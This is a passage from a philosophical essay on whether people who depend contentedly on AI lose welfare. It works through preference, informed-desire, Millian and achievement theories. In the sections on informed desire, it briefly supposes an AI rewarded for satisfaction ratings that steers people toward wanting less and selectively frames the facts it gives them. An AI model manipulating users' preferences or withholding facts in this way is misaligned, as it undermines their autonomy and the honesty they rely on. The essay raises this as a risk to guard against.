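| Elon University, May 14–18 (Rainie and Anderson) | US adults | whether AI, by replacing people in most tasks, "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" | 64% agree; 36% chose an opposing statement that AI will help people find greater purpose |

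Teslo reads the Blue Rose results as a rejection of AI even when it goes right, which may be too strong. Contented dependence assumes that AI's care is reliable, but respondents may not believe that even when a pollster asks them to assume it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. People who expect harm will want humans in charge for protection. Preference theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake, so someone who wanted human control purely for safety would lose nothing that counts if she turned out to be safe without it.

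The answers about work are harder to explain as fear. In an earlier and larger Blue Rose survey, 12,000 Americans considered a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most saw jobs as a source of dignity and purpose, and that on the whole they preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. Younger people and nonvoters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but even in those groups fewer than 30% did. Respondents seem to want work itself, or at least something they think only work provides.

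Such wants may not be firm. Blue Rose found that 58% of Americans would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that they want to slow development, not stop it. Americans are only about 4% of humanity. People also tend to favor the arrangements they grew up with, so a poll of Ruth's generation might find equally large majorities against going back to work.

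If contented dependence arrived within the lifetimes of the people in these polls, that last point would not help them much. They would live for years in a world they had not wanted, and step 2 of the argument would be false for them until their wants changed or they died. This matters particularly for a deliberate handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies favoring it and wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes. If the 30–40% estimate is anywhere near right, handover is far more popular among people who might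 have a say in bringing it about than among those who would have to live with it.

### Wants about a future one will not see

Most people alive now will be dead before a future like Ruth's arrives, since in her world no human has performed surgery for a century. Suppose Ada, Ruth's great-great-grandmother, is a surgeon today, strongly wants people to keep running their own affairs, and dies content in 2060, long before they stop. Whether later events make her worse off depends on which of her desires a preference theory counts.

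Philosophers usually cite Parfit's case of the stranger as the reason not to count every satisfied want toward a person's welfare. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and coming to want very much for the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. A theory that counts every want implies that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. He found this implausible, and so have most philosophers since. He thought it better to count only wants about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory.

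For most people in the polls, a wish that humans will still be in control in 2200 looks like the wish for the stranger's recovery. It is sincere and perhaps strong, but it isn't about their own lives. Ada's case may be different. If she spent thirty years training surgeons so that the craft would outlive her, the success of that work is arguably a fact about her life, and its failure, even after her death, could make her life go worse. Heathwood's version excludes even this, because events after her death can't make her both want something and believe she lacks it. Ben Bramble, who denies that anything can benefit people after death, would agree that she is unharmed.

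The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives such wishes some weight. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he remarks that an existential catastrophe would be bad from a preference-satisfactionist point of view because it would frustrate many strong preferences. If contented dependence frustrates similar wishes, and if those wishes count toward welfare, then Ada is worse off, and perhaps so are millions like her.

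This would refute the claim that humanity has lost nothing, but it would not show that the future is worse overall. Contented dependence might last for thousands of generations, and their satisfied wants would far outnumber the disappointed hopes of one generation. A historical precedent should also make Ada's supporters uneasy. Many people in medieval Europe wanted their descendants to keep the faith, and some gave their lives or fortunes for it. Their secular descendants have frustrated that want on an enormous scale, and few of them think they have made anyone's life in the thirteenth century go worse.

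## What people would want with full information

Informed-desire theorists still think a person's own wants determine what is good for her, but they deny that she benefits from getting things she wants by mistake. To judge Ruth's life, they would ask whether she would still choose it if she knew what surgery is like, how AI had influenced her as a child, and what else she could have done.

Preference theorists may not need this repair for everyday mistakes. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. A theory of actual wants can already explain why eating the pie is a bad idea, because being sick will frustrate many of their later wants. But Ruth, like anyone in contented dependence, gets what she wants all her life. If she is making a mistake, it will frustrate none of her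 wants, so a preference theorist can find a loss only by asking about wants she doesn't have.

### From Brandt's test to Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, and a desire counts as rational if it survives. Only the facts are allowed to influence the desire. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded rewards, evaluative language, the prestige of whoever supplies the facts, and even artificially induced relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

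The test can be very lenient. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life will withstand any amount of information, and by his definition these are rational. Sennett objects that the desire of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends could then pass. So could Ruth's need to be looked after, if AI had made it so deep that no fact could shift it. Brandt's test can rule out a preference that survives only through ignorance, but not an adaptive preference that formed early enough to withstand the facts.

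In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin bases well-being on the desires people would have if they appreciated the nature of what they were choosing. But in a passage Heathwood quotes, Griffin notes that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, yet giving it to him now would do him no favor unless it was part of training his palate. Similarly, Ruth might long to perform surgery if she were fully informed, but putting her in an operating theater as she is now would do her no good.

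Peter Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines giving a person flawless reasoning and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. For Railton, the actual person's good is whatever this adviser would want him to want if the adviser were about to take his place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

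David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should bother to improve those desires. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if wanting something makes it good, a better-informed desire doesn't seem to have anything to be more accurate about. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the information is about the thing desired. People want things because of what they think those things would be like, and they can be wrong about that. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Ruth would be in Alfred's position if she valued her AI's company because she thought it was fond of her, but it felt nothing.

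### Advising someone who is about to depend on AI

Suppose Omar is forty-five, and AI can now do his job better than he can. He can join a small group of people who keep practicing the old skills, or he can stop for good and rely on AI. He would like to stop. Railton's test would go like this:

1. Start with Omar as he is, with his tastes, habits, talents and friends. The answer will be about what is good for him, and his neighbor might get a different one.
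2. Give him all the facts, and the ability to reason and imagine without error. Omar-Plus knows how reliable the AI is and what its makers trained it to do. He also knows how easily Omar gets bored, how fast his skills will fade, and whether he could relearn them at sixty.
3. Acquaint him with the lives that are open to Omar. In the version of the theory that Shemmer (2011) sets out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the informed self has experienced all of them. Omar-Plus would have grown old in contented dependence, grown old among the people who kept their skills, and relied on an AI that later failed.
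4. Ask Omar-Plus what he would want Omar to want, if he were about to step back into Omar's life. What he wants for himself is irrelevant. He has no use for more information, for example, because he already has all of it.
5. Rank Omar's options by the answers.

Omar-Plus might well advise Omar to stop. Perhaps Omar worked mainly for the money, would love to spend his days on music and his garden, and would find the other practitioners dull company. The theory doesn't require a fully informed person to prefer skilled work. Railton warns against wishful thinking here, since some people might need unappetizing or philistine things to flourish.

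Other facts would turn Omar-Plus against dependence. He might know that the AI will break down in thirty years, or that Omar will be restless within three and by then unable to go back. He might also know that the makers reward the AI for high satisfaction ratings, so it will steer Omar toward wanting less. Railton thinks humans evolved to associate pleasure with lives that used a wide range of their abilities, and that in modern conditions what people are driven to seek may no longer be what would please them most. That is some reason to distrust the appeal of an easy life, though we can't infer from it how much Omar in particular would miss his work.

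Even if Omar-Plus approves, Omar may lose something. Railton distinguishes what is good for a person in some respect from what is best for him on balance. Omar's craft could be good for him even if giving it up is the right choice. The claim that he lost nothing would then be true only on balance, as it was for the hedonist.

The adviser also considers only what is good for one person at a particular time. Railton accepts that past choices can change what is good for someone, much as they can change his weight. If AI brings Ruth up to be incurious, Ruth-Plus has to advise an incurious person, and may reasonably conclude that ten years of surgical training would be wasted on her. So each generation's advisers could approve of a little more dependence for people as they then were, even if the result would have appalled the advisers of people alive today.

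Informed-desire theory neither supports nor refutes the claim that contented people have lost nothing. Their satisfaction is not enough to establish it, because they might want something else if they knew more, but a critic can't assume that they would. Whether they would depends on how particular people would respond to lives that nobody has yet lived, and nobody has that information.

### Whether anyone could give this advice

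David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that the adviser could not exist. Sobel's example in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) is a traditional Amish life. Not knowing what many other lives are like is part of the experience of that life, so an adviser who remembers those other lives can't experience it as an Amish person does. Ruth's contentment may be similar, since an adviser with a surgeon's memories would spend Ruth's afternoons noticing what was missing. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that the adviser's verdicts at different moments might then conflict, with no reason to trust one over another.

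Rosati's version, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, concerns personality. One has to be sensitive to appreciate a life of close attention to others and obtuse to appreciate a life of happy obtuseness, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't require anyone to become a different person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no stable character on which to base a preference.

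The usual reply is to require less of the adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, argues that Sobel's objections work only if the adviser must never make a mistake. It cites Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives two at a time and accept rough rankings, as people do with ice cream. It also cites Anton Tupa, who thinks an adviser could judge a life by knowing facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Norlin suggests counting only what a person is capable of knowing.

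These replies make the theory more workable, but Norlin's creates a problem in this case. Someone who grew up dependent on AI may be capable of knowing very little about running a hospital or governing a city. The less she can learn, the closer her informed wants will be to the ones she already has, so whatever life she is leading will tend to pass the test.

The order in which the adviser lives the lives could also settle the verdict. Railton hoped that one could build up a fully informed person through a series of small changes in belief, but he admitted that it was a big "if" whether the order of the changes would matter. With invented ratings out of ten, Omar-Plus might respond like this:

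| Order of experience | Dependent life | Skilled life | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent life first | 8 | 7 | dependent |
| Skilled life first | 6 | 8 | skilled |
| Average | 7 | 7.5 | skilled |

After a skilled life, Omar finds dependence empty, and after a dependent one, he finds skilled work a strain. In his later paper defending informed desires, Sobel says that careful testers of ice cream flavors would clean people's palates between flavors and vary the order, in case lingering toothpaste spoiled the first taste. That works because toothpaste is a distraction from the flavor. But a lifetime of work or ease changes the person doing the tasting, and we can't remove its effects to find out what Omar really thinks. Averaging his judgments gives an answer, but only as a compromise between two people formed by different histories.

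David Velleman raised a further problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The same facts can come as a list, a story or a film, and each may move people differently, so "vivid awareness of the facts" doesn't pick out one set of desires. Vividness can also mislead, as in Allan Gibbard's example of people who might lose the desire to eat in company if they vividly pictured what goes on inside their fellow diners. That hardly shows that company is bad for them. Ruth would think her life wasted after watching a film of a surgeon saving a child, but would feel lucky after one about a surgeon's divorce and night shifts. The best reply is probably to show her both films and many others, and trust only the preferences that stay the same whichever she sees. Some would, but if none of those concerned dependence, the theory would leave open whether dependence is bad for her.

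Rosati also worries that, even if the adviser reaches a verdict, Ruth might have no reason to care. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. If Ruth wants to be someone who faces the facts, she has a reason to listen. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is less optimistic. He describes David, who may feel nothing when he hears music, but whose informed self loves it and wants him to go to a festival. Zhuang thinks the informed self's love of music gives the actual David no reason to go.

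A cultivated adviser might also find his actual self pathetic and wish him ill, as Heathwood points out. The theorist could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is.

### When AI supplies the facts

An ideal adviser is imaginary, so people in contented dependence would have to estimate his advice. Railton thought that people mostly learn what is good for them by trial and error. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better, and gradually comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Ruth can't learn the value of a surgeon's skill this way because she never had it, and a week of simulated operations would not give her twenty years of practice. Omar could tell her about losing a skill because he lived before and after the change, but his generation will die out, and after that people would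 have only records. Railton says that people commonly live normal lives without ever recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

The information would probably come from the AI, which would know more than anyone else about medicine, history and Ruth herself, and could make a lost way of life vivid enough for Brandt's test. But it would also choose which facts to show her and how to present them. Brandt's test excludes the influence of the informant's prestige, yet an AI that has fed, taught and healed someone since birth has about as much prestige as an informant could have. If it also has an interest in her staying satisfied, her approval is weak evidence of what she would want with full information.

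This doesn't make the theory circular. On Railton's account, what Ruth-Plus would say depends on facts about Ruth and the world, whatever the AI tells Ruth. A dishonest AI could hide the answer without changing it, but nobody would be able to notice. Shemmer proposes that an adviser should give advice only if someone whom the person reasonably trusts could see the justification for it. In contented dependence, the AI might be the only one who could see it. People could reduce the problem by consulting systems from rival makers, keeping archives from before the change, and maintaining a few communities that still practice the old skills. These measures would help more if people set them up before they needed them.

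### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. *Against utilitarianism* notes the resemblance to Brandt's and Railton's theories and suggests that objections to them may apply here too. People's informed wishes might also never agree on much, and somebody has to decide whose wishes to include. And a procedure for deciding what AI should do for everyone can go against one person's good if her informed wishes differ from most people's.

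Yudkowsky's procedure would recommend lasting dependence if informed people turned out to prefer it, even though one of his aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. The result would also depend on when the AI did the extrapolation. If it extrapolated from people alive now, it would start with the majorities who want humans to make the major decisions, though full information might change their minds. If it waited for Ruth's generation, it would start with people whom AI had brought up and who had no way to check its work.

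## Mill's claim that some pleasures are better than others

An ideal adviser has to compare whole lives with complete information. John Stuart Mill proposed an easier comparison, in which real people who have enjoyed two pleasures say which they prefer. Mill was a hedonist, but he concluded that a contented life can be much worse than a discontented one.

### Quality and quantity

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), reprinted in an ethics textbook as *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, Mill says that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics had called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Earlier utilitarians replied that mental pleasures are safer, cheaper and longer-lasting than bodily ones. Mill agreed, but thought they could also have appealed to the quality of pleasures. He found it absurd to judge pleasure by quantity alone when people judge everything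 else by quality as well.

Mill added the kind of pleasure to the intensity and duration that Bentham counted. He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who know both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, Mill says its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters.

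Mill was sure that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if the fool were more satisfied. A creature with modest capacities can easily satisfy them all, but Mill denied that being content is the same as being happy. He thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

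Mill accepts welfarism and hedonism, and his objection is compatible with the first and apparently with the second. He would dispute the claim that people in contented dependence have as much welfare. Ruth came out 60 units ahead of the surgeon she might have been only because both women's pleasures were measured on one scale. If a surgeon's pleasures are better in kind, that lead may not show that Ruth has more welfare.

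### The pleasures that would survive

Mill's higher pleasures include those of the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments, as well as the intellect. The philosopher Ben Davies, in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, gives the example of an enjoyable but not particularly highbrow evening out with friends. By this standard, Ruth's friendships give her higher pleasures, and so do her stories if they engage her imagination. She misses the pleasure of working out a difficult diagnosis, and probably some of the satisfaction of helping people who need her. An AI could restore part of this by teaching her anatomy, which she could study out of interest, as people now study Latin.

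Mill's explanation of how people lose their taste for higher pleasures implies that dependence on AI could either revive that taste or destroy it. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that dies from lack of use, especially in young people whose work and company give it no exercise. He also says that people lose their intellectual tastes because they have no time or opportunity to indulge them. Reliable AI would provide the time, but it would also remove most of the practical reasons to exercise a difficult skill.

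Michael Hauskeller finds it fairly plausible that people would become bored and depressed without specifically human pleasures. If so, a society that stays content must have kept some higher pleasures, unless AI has changed people so much that they no longer get bored.

Ruth mostly receives her stories and does not write any. Mill described a happy life as having "a decided predominance of the active over the passive", and hers seems too passive to fit that description. But Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends a life of appreciation. He describes a man in front of a painting who wonders what the figures are doing, looks at it from several angles and is unsure whether he has understood the artist. This experience is good for the man even though he changes nothing in the world. Kraut thinks only a philistine would deny that a life full of great music or novels could be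 good for the person living it. If Kraut is right, a society of readers and listeners could have plenty of higher pleasure.

Such appreciation takes training, however. Kraut thinks the value of music lies in how it sounds to a trained ear, and that the best things in life become fully available only as people's powers mature. He contrasts this with a three-year-old who wants only the taste of chocolate cake and chooses it whenever she can, because she has never known anything better. She is fully satisfied, but her life is not going as well as it could. Ruth resembles the man with the painting if her stories have become more demanding as she has grown up, but she is closer to the child if they still repeat what pleased her at twelve.

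### The charge of inconsistency

Since the nineteenth century, critics including Henry Sidgwick, F. H. Bradley, T. H. Green and G. E. Moore have argued that a hedonist cannot hold Mill's view. *Mill's Higher Pleasures and the Choice of Character* (1992) sets out the problem as a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they contain more pleasure, then a difference in quality is only a difference in quantity, and enough of Ruth's pleasures could outweigh the surgeon's. If they are better for some other reason, such as being noble, then pleasure is not the only good and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

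Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to *Utilitarianism*, replies that this objection begs the question by assuming that only intensity and duration can make an experience more enjoyable. Mill thinks the nature of the experience can too. On this reading, a higher pleasure is better because it is more enjoyable, though there is no unit for measuring how much more. Mill can say that the nature of an experience just does matter, as Bentham had to say about intensity. Every theory of welfare eventually reaches a claim it can't explain further.

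Crisp thinks this makes Mill consistent, but not that it makes him right. If nobility can improve an experience that someone enjoys, it is hard to see why it could not also improve one that they don't enjoy. Mill's distinction therefore tends to lead away from hedonism, even if it does not contradict it.

David Brink goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*. He cites Mill's remark that people refuse to become fools mainly out of a sense of dignity. Like Green, Brink takes this to mean that the judges enjoy using their higher capacities because they see that doing so is valuable. On his reading, happiness consists in exercising those capacities, and the judges' preferences are evidence of what is valuable. *Mill's Progressive Principles*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Brink does not claim the case for this reading is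 conclusive.

Which of these readings we accept affects who has to answer Mill's objection. On Crisp's reading, a hedonist who defends contented dependence has to answer it, but can fairly complain that nobody has explained why the kind of pleasure matters. On Brink's reading, the objection is easier to understand, but a strict hedonist can reject it, as they would any theory that values something besides pleasure. The objection is still welfarist, because exercising her capacities is supposed to be good for Ruth herself.

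### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp uses an imaginary choice to show why someone might want to add quality to Bentham's sum. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and friendship, and die at 77. The alternative is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of being drunk in a bath. The angel can't get rid of the oyster life, so he offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

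Kraut traces the idea back to J. M. E. McTaggart's *The Nature of Existence* (1927), in which a human has a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. McTaggart concluded that a creature with very little consciousness, and only slightly more pleasure than pain, would still have a better life than the human if it lived long enough.

In this table of invented figures, each year of Haydn's life contains ten thousand times as much net pleasure as a year of the oyster's.

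| Life | Net pleasure per year | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haydn | 10 | 77 years | 770 |
| Oyster | 0.001 | 77 years | 0.077 |
| Oyster | 0.001 | 770,000 years | 770 |
| Oyster | 0.001 | 1 million years | 1,000 |

Making Haydn happier only postpones the result. The same result arises when we compare two people, and with much smaller numbers. Ruth's neighbor Paul, whose dull days give him one unit of net pleasure a year, would overtake the surgeon's 280 units if AI medicine kept him alive past the age of 280 with the same yearly pleasure.

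Some hedonists accept this. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* argues that enough small things always add up to more than one big one, as enough amoebas would outweigh a whale. Kraut's counterexample is a student who writes many C papers but never becomes a better student than one who writes a smaller number of A papers. Neither analogy settles whether the goodness of a life adds up, as weight does, or depends on the quality of what is in it, as a student's reputation does.

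Kraut also considers whether repeated pleasure might lose value over time. Suppose each year of life counts for 1% less than the one before. Paul's total can then never reach 100, while the surgeon's falls only to about 201. The surgeon's life therefore comes out better than Paul's without distinguishing higher from lower pleasures. But this also implies that a year at the age of 300 is worth about a twentieth of a year in infancy that felt just as good. Crisp's oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first, and a hedonist needs some reason to count the later one for less.

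Kraut prefers to say that the best human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of oyster pleasure. He thinks experience makes this self-evident and that it needs no further explanation. Crisp also accepts that enough of one pleasure can be better than any amount of another, but he admits that this is puzzling, because if we lined up pleasures from the most bodily to the most intellectual, a small step somewhere along the line would have to make an infinite difference.

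### What absolute priority would mean

On the strictest version of Mill's view, any gain in higher pleasure, however small, is worth any loss of lower pleasure. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, tests this against three lives. With numbers added for illustration, the first has 100 units of pleasure from books and none from dessert, the second has none from books and 100 from dessert, and the third has 95 from books and 100 from dessert. Most people would choose the third, but the strict view ranks the first highest because it has five more units of pleasure from books. Crisp similarly thinks it rational to give up *Northanger Abbey* for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure, provided one can keep the rest of Jane Austen.

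If higher pleasures had absolute priority, people should refuse any amount of comfort from AI that meant losing even a small amount of higher pleasure. They should also hand over every chore that kept them from their books, so they might have reason to depend on AI a great deal. The view is even harder to accept when we compare populations. Beaumont describes an "Extreme Conclusion", on which one person whose quality of life is marginally higher outweighs any number of people with good lives, so one surgeon could outweigh ten billion people like Ruth.

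Mill may not have meant anything so strong. Beaumont notes that Mill's judges refuse only as much of the lower pleasure as their nature is capable of, which is at most a lifetime's worth. He also suggests that Mill was ranking whole ways of living, so someone like Socrates could sometimes choose dessert over a book. Davies similarly proposes that people can reasonably stay in with a takeaway and bad television, but that no amount of bodily pleasure would make up for permanently losing the capacity for mental pleasure.

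This version suits contented dependence better, because the loss of skills there is permanent. But Ruth still has much of her capacity for mental pleasure. Mill ranked an educated person above an ignoramus, and a person of feeling and conscience above a selfish one. Beaumont points out that it is unclear whether the first ranking still holds when the ignoramus has feeling and conscience, which may describe Ruth. Davies adds that he would not give up all bodily pleasure for any amount of mental pleasure either. If most people feel the same, their refusal to become pigs may show only that they want both kinds.

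### Whether the judges are reliable

Mill called the judges' preference an "unquestionable fact" but gave no evidence that anyone had asked them. Plenty of people who can enjoy serious books spend most evenings on something easier. Mill attributed such choices to weakness of character or to having already lost the capacity for higher pleasures. Both things happen, but if he allows no other explanation, hardly any choice could count against his claim.

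The judges may also be biased by their education. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan's remark that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows do appreciate physical pleasures. He would choose reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of a mild massage. But people who have spent decades learning to read closely are likely to rate reading highly, and Mill's test gives no weight to the preferences of anyone who never learned.

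Pride is a more serious problem. Mill himself mentioned it as one possible name for people's unwillingness to sink to a lower way of living. He told the judges to ignore any feeling of moral obligation, but he didn't tell them to ignore shame. A professor's dread of becoming a fool reflects how she feels about fools, and it is poor evidence of how much a fool enjoys his day. She may also just be attached to the life she has, as Ruth is to hers.

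Nobody has lived two whole lives, so every judge has to extrapolate. Crisp answers that human beings eat, sleep and play, and therefore know more about being a pig than a pig knows about being human. By the same argument, a surgeon today knows something of Ruth's life from her own weekends, while Ruth knows nothing of an operating theater. But weekends are a poor guide to a life without work, because much of their pleasure comes from the contrast with work. Omar, who lived through the change, is better placed to judge than either woman, although at sixty he might have lost interest in his old ambitions anyway.

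Once Omar's generation has died, nobody will pass Mill's test, and Ruth's approval of her life will count for no more than the fool's approval of his. But Crisp takes Mill to mean that the judges' verdict is only evidence of which pleasure is better, so surgery could still have offered a better pleasure even with no one left to judge.

Even if it did, it might be too late for Ruth to benefit. Crisp points out that, on Mill's view, people who don't enjoy philosophy gain nothing from it, and the same goes for surgery. If she missed a better kind of pleasure, the time to act was before she was twelve, while she still wanted to be a surgeon.

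## The objection from achievement

Mill's objection was that Ruth's pleasures might be worse in kind than a surgeon's. The objection from achievement is that even if her pleasures are just as good, she has lost something because she no longer does anything both difficult and worthwhile. If achievement is good for people in itself, a life with little of it is worse even for someone who never misses it.

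### What an achievement is

Bradford (2016), summarizing her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product can have no value in itself, like being on top of a mountain, but the process must be hard for the person doing it. Tying shoelaces is not normally an achievement, but it is for Jim, a one-armed man in Bradford's example. Taking a helicopter to the summit of Everest is not an achievement for anyone. Competence means roughly that people know what they are doing, which excludes winning the lottery but allows for some luck, as in the development of penicillin.

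People usually try to avoid difficulty, so its value needs explaining. Bradford explains it through perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. She counts both reason and the will among these capacities. Difficult activities exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason, so achievements are good for the achiever whatever they produce. A valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, makes an achievement better still.

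The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a different account in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's paired papers, *Games and the Good* (2006). He argues that people achieve something when they realize a goal and had good reason to believe they would. He treats this as the practical counterpart of knowledge. When people know something, their minds match the world, and the match isn't just luck. Achievement involves the same kind of match, except that people bring it about by changing the world to fit what they had in mind.

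Hurka also offers a simple model of which achievements are best. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose an operation has two stages, each with two steps.

| Activity | Goals achieved | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unrelated small tasks | 7 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| A successful operation | 4 steps, 2 stages, 1 cure | (4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + 7 = 17 |
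| The same operation, but the patient dies through bad luck | 4 steps, 2 stages | (4 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 10 |
| Asking an AI to cure the patient | 1 cure | 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Ruth could get everything she asks for and still achieve very little. A plan with more parts can fail in more places, which also helps explain why achievements are hard.

Ruth may still achieve something on both accounts. Bradford counts raising a family and cultivating good relationships as achievements, because both are difficult. Ruth has close friends, and if she has kept them through quarrels and long illnesses, she did that herself.

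It is less clear that achievement is good for the achiever. Crisp, in *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, imagines beings just like humans who are capable of great things but are characteristically lazy and vulgar. He sees no reason to think that their good depends on fulfilling their nature. He also thinks that rest and amusement are as typical of human beings as meaningful work. This is a problem for Bradford's explanation. An objective-list theorist could put achievement on the list without deriving it from human nature, but then nothing would explain why it belongs there.

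Achievement might also be valuable without being part of anyone's welfare. *Achievement, wellbeing, and value* (2016) notes that people can sacrifice their well-being for it, as a painter might ruin her health to finish a picture. If so, a world without great achievements could be missing something even if nobody in it was worse off. Welfarists would deny that this makes the world worse, so the dispute would be about welfarism, not about how well Ruth's life goes.

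### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge an achievement by the value of the output, how much the person contributed to producing it, how much effort or time it took, and whether the person did it voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three but mostly doesn't affect the fourth. An achievement gap opens when valuable work gets done but no human contributed enough to earn much credit for it.

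The gap is obvious when a machine takes over a whole job, but it can also appear when people work alongside machines. Danaher and Nyholm mention warehouse workers who follow routes planned by an algorithm. They compare people who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but is not the performance. Even a machine's designers may play only a small part in what it achieves. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Its designers built and supervised it, but it developed its own strategies, some of which surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the designers were not responsible for its winning moves in any meaningful sense.

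The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers while working with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics. By Alpöge's account, he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was natural to feel "a loss of a principal guiding light", although he also saw the start of something far greater for science. The proof is extremely valuable, and Alpöge chose to pursue it, but his part in producing it shrank as the work went on. He deserves credit, though less than if he had found the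 whole proof himself.

People contributed much less to a result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude found in August 2026. According to Scientific American, they offered little more than encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going", which requires no knowledge of number theory. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier ones. That was probably difficult, so it may have been an achievement too, but they were understanding a discovery rather than making it.

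Some philosophers doubt that automation threatens achievement in general. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* argues that the idea rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the claim that automation creates some achievement gaps from the stronger claim that people lose opportunities for achievement on balance. For instance, an AI that takes over animation might let thousands of amateurs direct films. In contented dependence, the stronger claim is surely true of necessary work, because people can no longer do it, but it may be false of everything else they do.

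### Whether the intuition can be explained away

A hedonist can reply that people prize achievement for reasons that don't show it to be good in itself. Crisp suggests that hunter-gatherers who brought back more food gained esteem and status, so people came to value accomplishment. He adds that people usually enjoy most of the supposed goods on objective lists, and enjoyment may be what makes them worth having.

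Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) describes a similar process within a single life. He began studying philosophy because it made him happy. The happiness reinforced the desire, and eventually he wanted to study philosophy for its own sake and would have continued for a while even if it had stopped making him happy. The paradox of hedonism strengthens the effect, because people who care about things other than happiness tend to be happier. If this is right, even a person's sincere desire to achieve things, and not merely to enjoy herself, comes from happiness.

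Silverstein also argues that wanting something for its own sake does not prove it is good for us. His example, much like Parfit's addictive drug, is a cigarette that almost everyone craves and nobody enjoys.

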